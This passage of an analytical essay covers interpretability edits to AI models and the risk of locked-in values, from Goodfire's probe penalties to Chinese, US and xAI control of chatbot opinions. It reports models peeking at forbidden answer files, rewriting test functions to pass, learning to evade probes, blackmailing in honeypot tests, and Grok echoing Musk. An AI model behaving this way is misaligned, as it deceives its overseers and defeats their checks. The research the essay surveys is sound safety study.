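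With this penalty, the model kept nearly all the benefits of preference training, and its sycophancy stayed close to the earlier level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data and penalising individual answers mainly slowed training, so the model learned less of everything.

Training can shrink ν by making the model's preferences less sensitive to sycophancy, or by making the model represent sycophancy less. A developer would usually want the first, since a model that cannot recognise flattery may not detect it in its own responses. In one image experiment, the same penalty made the model stop encoding the unwanted concept. But OLMo still represented sycophancy clearly enough for a newly trained probe to detect it perfectly.

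### Penalising what a probe reads

Goodfire's best-known experiment was about cheating. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle called Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. The exact number was in a separate file, which the model had instructions not to open. A correct answer earned the same reward whether or not the model had opened the file.

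The researchers found a direction that distinguished forbidden from permitted actions and measured it at one layer throughout each attempt. If M is an attempt's highest reading, and M̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these readings in a group of 32 attempts, the adjusted reward is

r′ = r − λ(M − M̄)/σ

with λ at most 0.4. Suppose two attempts each earn r = 1, the mean reading is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. At full strength, an attempt that peeked and has a reading of 4 is left with 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. An honest attempt with a reading of 1 gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so training now favours honesty.

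Under ordinary training, peeking rose from about 15 per cent of attempts to 100 per cent within ten updates. With the penalty, it almost disappeared in about the same time, and by the end the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles without peeking. Using a random direction instead had no such effect. Discarding the attempts in which the model peeked worked in only one run out of three.

The change also carried over to chess puzzles, on which the model had not trained. The original model peeked at a forbidden solution file in 30 per cent of chess games. Ordinary Countdown training raised this to 99 per cent, while training with the penalty lowered it to 0.4 per cent or less. This suggests that the penalty affected more than the habit of opening one file, but it is weak evidence about cheating in general because both tasks involved a forbidden file. Calling the Countdown result "honest"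 is also generous, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and a model could succeed by noticing this.

Another experiment used the same approach to discourage harmful answers in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. But the penalty also made the models much less useful. They refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests, and after longer training they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well for harmlessness.

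### Satisfying the probe

Many researchers think developers should never train on a probe's readings. Such training can lower the reading by stopping the model from cheating, but also by teaching it to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the developer loses the probe as a warning system and gains false confidence. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about training against deception detectors. Booth's *TIME* report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes such training as taboo among some researchers.

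Goodfire's theory explains why the danger is real. Suppose a developer removes a concept's direction from one layer of a simple linear network and continues training. Let x be the unwanted feature, δ the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, w the direction that the output reads, and P the operation that removes the old direction. The new encoding of x then changes at the rate

−(Pw) · E[δx]

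where E is the average over the training examples. The rate is zero only if the network's errors have no correlation with x. If x helps with the task, removing it causes exactly such errors, so training immediately starts to rebuild the concept along another direction that the output can read. Nothing here requires the model to intend to hide anything.

Fel and colleagues reply that researchers can usually find the concept again. If it has moved to another direction, they can train a new linear probe. If it has become nonlinear, a small neural network may still detect it. Fel and colleagues also distinguish two ways of using a probe in training. The training algorithm can use the probe's reading as a fixed number in the reward, which makes it favour some attempts over others, or it can calculate how to change the activations to lower the reading. In the Countdown experiment, the original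 probe's accuracy stayed at 87 to 90 per cent with the first method but fell from 98 to 57 per cent with the second. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Newly trained probes reached 97 to 98 per cent in every case. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an earlier project on hallucinations, also reports that its probe still worked as a monitor after training.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the probe must always stop detecting misconduct, but it leaves an important gap. Fel and colleagues tested the probes on Countdown by having the trained model process attempts written by the original model. The results therefore show that the trained model still represents the old kind of cheating when it reads an example, but not that a probe would catch a new kind that the trained model had developed. Retraining a probe also requires labelled examples of the misconduct, which a developer may not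 have if the model has learned to conceal it.

Repeatedly updating a linear edit can even make it harder to detect that a network still uses the concept being removed. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues removed the latest linear trace of a concept at least once every ten steps. A linear probe then found almost no trace of the concept, but the network continued to use it through a nonlinear code. The network reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with a maximum of about 65 per cent without the concept.

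Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report less favourable results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could cheat on by rewriting the function that ran the tests. They reduced the reward when a probe trained on examples from other tasks detected cheating, but the model still learned to cheat in most of the ten runs. It first exploited the probe's existing mistakes. Later its internal representations shifted too, even though the probe's output was used only as a number in the reward, an approach that had seemed safer in Goodfire's experiments.

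A shift of this kind may mean that the model has learned to fool the probe, or that it has stopped representing cheating as deceptive because training rewarded it so often, much as people can stop noticing a rule that everyone breaks. In either case, the developer loses the warning.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Honest success was easy to learn on Countdown, whereas the programming model was solving only about 35 per cent of problems when cheating began to rise sharply. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems reduced cheating, which makes sense if honest work then brings more reward. Probes trained on cheating in the same environment also worked much better, suppressing cheating even in new runs, although the model's representations still shifted away from them.

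Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that made random mistakes, and one with 70 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that had scored 70 per cent or higher before training. A model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. A developer who chooses a probe only by its accuracy on existing examples may therefore choose badly.

### Teaching reasons without editing internals

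Proponents of the protection argument also have to show that editing adds something to ordinary training. Anthropic's best evidence that ordinary training works is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes fine-tuning older Claude models to stop them blackmailing people or committing sabotage in honeypots.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation. These were similar to the honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt the AI to misbehave. Misconduct on the honeypots fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with almost three times as much data it reached about 1 per cent. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in a separate, broader audit.

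A different dataset, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas and so had nothing to gain from misconduct, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of one) matched the result from 85 million tokens of honeypot-like cases. The model also did better in the broader audit. The reasons seem to have been essential, because the misconduct rate was 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

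Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also improved behaviour in new situations. In one experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results depend partly on honeypots, which a model might recognise. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this risk by using models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

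Their results also affect how to interpret the audit of Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on test-like cases may have improved its score without removing much of its underlying disposition to misbehave, and steering helped expose the difference.

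Teaching reasons is not a general solution either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also argues that developers increasingly need tools for looking inside models because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The success of *Teaching Claude Why* shows that alignment training can generalize, but it would be unwise to assume that it usually does.

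Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Goodfire's penalty addresses that case. A developer could use both, teaching the model why cheating is wrong and using a probe to check its activations when training rewards cheating. If the developer also trains on that probe, it would be sensible to reserve other probes for checking only.

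### How much understanding protection requires

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the ambitious version of the protection argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for a tool like an MRI scan that would identify lying, power-seeking and many other problems in an AI model. Developers would diagnose a fault, treat it and scan the model again. His goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he thought the full tool was likely within five to ten years, but he worried that powerful AI might arrive first.

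Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once worked towards a similarly complete understanding but now takes what it calls a pragmatic approach. It recommends choosing a practical safety problem, trying simple methods such as prompting and steering first, and judging progress by performance on a measurable task. Sparse autoencoders had disappointed the team. They helped it discover unexpected things inside models but often did worse than simpler methods when the team already knew what to look for. The team has not ruled out the ambitious approach, and Cammarata's work on readable neurons gives some new reason for optimism about it.

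The audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports the pragmatic view, because a simple vector exposed an important problem even though nobody fully understood the model. But without full understanding, a developer can't fully guarantee that an edit has removed a disposition. They would need to know that no other mechanism in the model can produce it, and a good result on one task doesn't establish that. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts about lying. It could pass every available test and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

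Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms, but now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey. The evidence so far supports using edits to test models and to reduce known problems during training, but not relying on them to remove unknown problems. The models in Goodfire's experiments were also only about one three-hundredth the size of the largest commercial systems, according to Booth. Thomas Fel thinks larger models will represent concepts more cleanly, but this has not yet been shown at full scale.

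### Do protective edits take sides?

Most of these edits did not require anyone to settle a contested value. Developers of every political outlook want to know whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The cheating experiment is just as easy to defend, since the instructions forbade opening the file. Sycophancy was also straightforward in the form Fel and colleagues measured, where a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure. It would be harder to say how firmly a model should hold a moral opinion when a user disagrees.

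Preventing harmful answers involves more judgement. Fel and colleagues considered only versions of their models that answered at least 80 per cent of safe requests. Whether someone would accept a model that refuses one safe request in five might depend on how they weigh free access to information against preventing harm. Fel also hopes the method could make a model ignore gender when it screens job applications. Many people would welcome that, but a supporter of positive discrimination might want the model to take gender into account.

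*Teaching Claude Why* involves the most contested values of all, although it doesn't edit the model's internals directly. The best honeypot training data came from instructing the model to argue loudly against a rule it considered unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. Safety is a good reason to want this from an AI whose judgement nobody can yet verify. But this deference is also a position in an old dispute about conscience and authority, and someone who believes in civil disobedience could reasonably object to it.

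## How an edited model could lead to locked-in values

A developer that makes its model leave final decisions to humans has set a contested value but hasn't locked it in. The developer can choose a different value for its next model, and people who object can use another company's model. Lock-in would require the value to last far longer and to survive attempts to change it.

### Setting, entrenching and locking in

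*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as stable if an imaginary observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours would judge it very likely to persist for a very long time. A feature becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

Their main worry is global value lock-in. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. They reserve the term for cases that last at least millions of years. The definition covers rulers who could change course but never will. They acknowledge that it has a weakness, because it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current opinions from a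 thoughtful society that has finished changing its mind.

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence" rather than lock-in. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he applies the term to effects that could easily not have occurred, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. For example, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, that outcome could affect the far future even if the US system of government later changed beyond recognition. He sees lock-in as a large amount of path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

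MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. The variance would fall by a third if events this century made either outcome about 79% likely. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it covers much more than AI models' values, including who settles space and whether rulers become immortal.

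Setting a value, entrenching it for years and locking it in differ in degree. A developer that edits its chatbot to favour one side on immigration has set a value. The edit might affect an election, but the developer can quickly undo it and users can switch to another chatbot.

A state could entrench the same value by making the edited model standard in its schools and courts. Pupils would learn history from the model, and judges would use it to draft rulings. After twenty years, many teachers would have absorbed the value as pupils, and courts would be citing precedents drafted with the model, so replacing the model would no longer remove the value. A new government or a change in public opinion could still remove it, but only slowly.

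AI systems that enforce a constitution could lock in values. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AI system to understand a constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. The power puts that system in charge of all military and police AI and has it stop anyone from building AI forces with other loyalties. The power also stores copies of the system's weights in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still follow the constitution, much as if Americans could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret theirs. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, but each would need far better interpretability than exists today to verify the loyalties of the other's AI systems.

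### Why lock-in might be feasible

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such arrangements will become technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution with AGI could preserve a detailed record of its values, have AI systems act on them and, if it were powerful enough, prevent anyone from interfering.

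Past rulers could not preserve their values reliably. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but traditional religion gradually returned after his death. Writing helps preserve values, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store an artificial mind that had discussed the founders' values with them at length, then consult it whenever a new question arose.

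Digital storage can be almost free of errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and go with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001 per cent. A fire or earthquake would damage neighbouring copies together, so the institution would also spread them around the world.

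Carrying out the values is harder, because an AI system has to keep learning to be useful, and what it learns might change its values. Error correction cannot prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for important decisions the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and have them reach a joint judgement. It could also frequently reset working systems to a tested state. If a particular argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could shield them from it, or even halt philosophical inquiry.

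Interpretability would help the institution check its AI systems for loyalty. Supervisors could look for signs that a system doubted the institution's founding principles, or alter the system's beliefs to find out what it would do if it were sure nobody was testing it. Anthropic did something close to this in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regime could use the same technique to find AI systems that only pretended to share its ideology.

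To prevent disruption, the institution would need uncontested military and economic power. AI systems would run its army and economy, so it would not depend on soldiers or workers who might rebel. They could outnumber humans and watch them as closely as necessary. The institution might tolerate dissent as long as it stopped people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or leaving for parts of space outside its control. Its AI systems would also never die, so power would not pass to successors with other ideas. That advantage may be modest for human rulers, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

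Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and disruption are solid. They are less certain that AI systems would carry out the values faithfully for so long, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by stagnating completely.

They claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or would come soon after AGI. They also don't claim that it would necessarily be bad, since people might want to make basic rights permanent. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could never change, or perhaps most people would reach similar moral views after enough thought. They don't claim that lock-in requires a dominant institution either. Values might settle without much effort once people had stopped dying, technology had stopped changing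 and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

### From an edit to lock-in

The 2022 argument does not depend on value editing, because ordinary training could also supply loyal AI systems if it worked well enough. For an edit to a present-day model to end in lock-in, five things would have to happen:

1. The edit takes hold, so the model acts on the new value even in unfamiliar situations.
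2. The value carries over to the models that replace it.
3. Those models have real influence over people and institutions.
4. Rivals cannot displace them.
5. The controller never revises the value.

If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 33 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much the overall chance depends on whether the individual objections are merely plausible or close to decisive.

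Current edits often affect the wrong values or change what a model says without changing what it does. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that optimising an AI system towards any fixed formal statement of values will not keep it aligned as it becomes more capable, acts more independently and meets new circumstances. It accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a narrow tool that people monitor from outside. If this is right, an edit is most likely to hold in narrow, monitored tools, which are also the systems least able to lock in anyone's values.

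But a controller may not need an exact result. Finnveden and colleagues point out that someone might prefer an AI system that mostly shares their values to a long line of human successors who each drift a little further from those values. A dominant institution could also use slow, expensive methods, because no competitor would be forcing it to hurry. An edit that misses its target could still lock in a value that nobody intended.

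An edit to a model's values may not carry over when the developer replaces the model, which happens often. Anthropic moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 in less than a year. A steering vector made for one model generally won't work in a separately trained successor, which can represent the same concept along a different direction. The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that software is immortal in principle but changes and decays in practice, and that firms, cities and nations outlive their members but often change greatly in their values too.

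This is a good objection to the idea that an edit will last just because someone can copy the weights, but it is weaker against a controller that repeats the edit in every new model. A value could also carry over less deliberately. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) suggests that a model's character may influence later models through the data it leaves behind, the habits of a company's staff and what the public has come to expect. One generation of AI will also help to develop the next, so an edited model that grades its successor's training answers, for instance, could pass on a value even after everyone has forgotten the edit. These routes are plausible, but MacAskill and Davidson do not measure how strong they are.

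**Gaining influence.** A model's values may matter little if humans decide what it does. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that someone determined to seize power will usually ignore an AI system's objections, split the task into harmless-looking parts or fine-tune the model. Similarly, if a company asked its AI how much computing power to devote to safety research, market pressure and the priorities of the company's leaders would probably affect the decision much more than the AI's character.

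They reply that people often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may have only weak opinions and be content with many kinds of answer. A slight lean in the chatbot's answers could then have a large total effect across hundreds of millions of conversations. An AI's character could also be decisive in rare emergencies. In 1991, Soviet commanders refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems held such positions, their values could decide whether a coup succeeded. Chatbots have much less power than that, so the chain from an edited model to locked-in values becomes more credible as governments and armies hand more of their work to AI.

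**Keeping out rivals.** Users who dislike a model's values can switch to another, and businesses can customise an open one. Competition may also push every developer towards whatever character sells best. But developers still have some freedom, as the differences between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok show. MacAskill and Davidson expect only a handful of leading developers, and perhaps just one at the crucial time. Progress might also be too fast for the market to punish unpopular choices. A state could also exclude rivals by law. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes an expansive effort by the US federal government to dictate the values of widely used models.

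Even complete control within one country would fall well short of global lock-in. Hanson thinks it unlikely that any organisation will use AI to take over the world, largely because he doubts that one system will rapidly outgrow all the others. He worries more about the proposed remedies, because an authority strong enough to restrain competition between value systems, so that humanity can reflect on them, might itself freeze values. MacAskill's 2025 essay replies to part of this by arguing that if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely and lock in different values there, without any of them conquering the rest.

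**Never revising the value.** Controllers change their minds, as most people do over a lifetime. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might reflect at length or give up power. He also has a principled reason for leaving values open. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can see yet.

But a controller without equals may never hear that argument. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that powerful people may reflect better when they meet equals who disagree with them, and that most of this benefit comes from having 10 to 100 powerholders instead of one. Value editing could make the isolation worse, because a controller who consulted a model edited to share their opinions would hear those opinions repeated by what seemed to be an independent adviser. Successors might not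 raise new doubts either, because most future minds may be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen.

A controller could also lock in its values without planning to from the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. At a constant risk of 10 per cent per decade, the chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. But if the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each period after that, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. A government that made its edited model standard in schools and courts could therefore start a process that ended in lock-in, even if at first it only wanted to win the next few elections.

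### Models that repeat their users' beliefs

Values could also become locked in without any controller intending it. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to many users and later learn from what those users say. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop can entrench a population's existing beliefs, including false ones.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and listens to the AI, which forms its own estimate from what people believe. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. People wrongly treat the AI as an independent source, although part of what it tells them is their own opinion coming back. Each trip around the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by

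(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25 and the echo fades. With both weights at 0.2, the multiplier is 4 and the echo grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth if and only if the multiplier is 1 or less. In all 15 simulated runs with a multiplier of 1.1, the group became confident of a wrong answer.

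The same equations indicate what could happen after a temporary edit, in which someone shifts the AI's estimate once and then stops. If the multiplier is below 1, new measurements eventually outweigh the shift. If it is above 1, the echo sustains the shift, and the group's belief never fully recovers.

The threshold seems easy to cross when there are many users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people. When values are contested, there may also be no correct answer to measure. The loop could still make permanent an opinion that arose early by chance.

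The researchers also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority they consulted. The authority seemed to be an expert but took its views from the group. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one extreme. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about people, because one model played every part and its own leanings may have contributed to the result. The simulated people also never encountered new evidence about the world.

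Evidence from real users is more relevant but mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those most related to morality, politics or religion, and arranged them in a tree. Their diversity score is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree. Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

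They then examined the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Other influences on diversity should mostly change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend might be due to the switch. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, diversity also declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

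Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments. The data also record what people wrote about rather than what they believed. If someone stops asking about religion and asks only about elections, the messages become less diverse even if that person's views on both stay the same. The study is a reason to look for a feedback loop, but it does not establish that AI models are narrowing people's values.

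### Building moral change into a model

If models tend to repeat present values, one remedy would be to train them to expect those values to change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this progress alignment in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries. Each model stands in for people of its century, and questionnaires measure its values on 19 dimensions.

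Three kinds of test then take an AI system through the centuries in order. The first measures whether it keeps up with changing values, and the second whether it anticipates later ones. The third simulates the feedback loop by also training the historical model on the AI's outputs, then checks whether the two models move towards the values of later centuries or fall behind.

Qiu and colleagues compared two strategies. One repeatedly aligns the AI with the latest values, while the other projects the trend in values forward. If approval of a practice fell from 80 to 60 per cent in a century, a straight-line projection would aim for 40 per cent in the next. Neither strategy did consistently better. With one common training method, following the latest values anticipated future values slightly better than projecting the trend did. The team calls these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts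 are in English, and the historical models reflect the values of their own centuries only to a limited extent.

The tests also raise a philosophical problem because they count movement towards later values as progress. The abolition of slavery fits that assumption, but someone who projected the trend while the Atlantic slave trade was expanding might have predicted that slavery would become more acceptable. A model trained to anticipate moral change could be less likely to lock in the opinions of its own time, but whoever chose the trend it follows would still be deciding a contested question.

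## Who sets contested values and what interpretability adds to their power

Governments and companies already use rules, training and prompts to decide how language models handle contested questions. What value editing adds to their power depends on how much control those methods already give them.

### China's tests for chatbots

China has the most explicit rules. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They bar models from producing content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article also bans content that few people would defend, such as the promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred. Providers that discover illegal output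 must stop it, correct the problem (for instance by training the model further) and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these fairly abstract rules. It lists 31 kinds of risk, eight of them under core socialist values, and at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. A reference appendix explains how to check this. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Of 300 questions sampled from each of these two sets, the model should refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the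 second.

The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a chatbot that refused to discuss China at all would fail. The state wants models that avoid some political questions and discuss closely related ones, which takes some precision. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so leading developers presumably think they can meet it with the methods it describes, mainly keyword lists, classifiers and further training. The standard also mentions machine unlearning, but as a way to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The American editors of the English translation doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

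### Ideology in AI that the US government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to models that federal agencies buy. Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the two principles he set out, models must answer factual questions truthfully and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

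Neutrality is hard to define neutrally. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Someone who considers systemic racism a well-documented fact would say that a model that avoids the subject is biased.

The government has since softened some of its contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for many agencies, issued a new clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Under the clause, GSA no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead asks contractors to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.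 Vought's instructions to agencies remain in force until December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. The Pentagon issued its own guidance the day after the GSA clause took effect (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). In it, the Pentagon gives buyers standard contract language and tells them that compliance is mandatory, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

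The order had not visibly changed the market by June 2026, when the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 per cent of the time.

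Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon) was over how the customer could use the company's AI system, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. The department wanted to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its restrictions. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company is still fighting in court, and ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The dispute could have arisen even if both sides had agreed with every opinion Claude expressed.

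Limits on use and a model's values overlap in one place, the model's refusals. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* quotes a March 2026 draft under which a model could not refuse a government request on the basis of its vendor's own policies. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a vendor might have had to change the model to comply.

### What developers write for themselves

Outside China, developers mostly choose their models' values themselves. Anthropic says it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on the 2026 version of its constitution, but it decided whom to ask and which comments to accept. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The most basic of the five is faithfulness to what people intend, within limits that OpenAI sets. Microsoft's draft code of conduct,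 which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control ahead of capability and of finishing the task. Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

These documents let outsiders see a rule and object to it, though they don't show whether the model follows it. OpenAI told Fox News, for *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, that under the Model Spec ChatGPT should take an objective point of view, and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses show detectable political bias. That figure is far lower than the *Post*'s 80 per cent, but the two measure different things. OpenAI's covers ordinary use, where most conversations have nothing to do with politics, while the *Post* asked only political questions and tested a particular model.

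### How xAI changed Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI is the best-documented case of a controller adjusting a model to suit its own opinions. In summer 2025, a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk often raises, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

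*The New York Times* then measured the wider effect by asking Grok 41 questions from a political survey under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. By 11 July 2025, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the *Times* in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so on those issues the changes had the opposite of the effect he wanted. A version for businesses that ran without xAI's political instructions gave much more neutral answers.

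Early that July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Within days Grok was praising Hitler, a far worse side effect. xAI withdrew the instruction and apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to users' extremist posts, so the instruction may not have been the whole cause.

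A controller's opinions can evidently end up in a model's answers even without instructions to include them. When someone asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject so that it could agree with the company. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but knew who had made it. xAI then told Grok to rely on independent analysis.

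Changing Grok's general outlook has proved difficult. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a study in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing on contentious questions among major models released by late summer 2025. An xAI spokesperson later called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". Yet in the *Post*'s June 2026 test, 40 per cent of Grok 4.3's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. It produced more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still fewer than left-leaning ones. On trans rights, however, it argued only for Musk's position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, which is plausible, although a single topic is weak evidence.

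### Safety methods in a censor's hands

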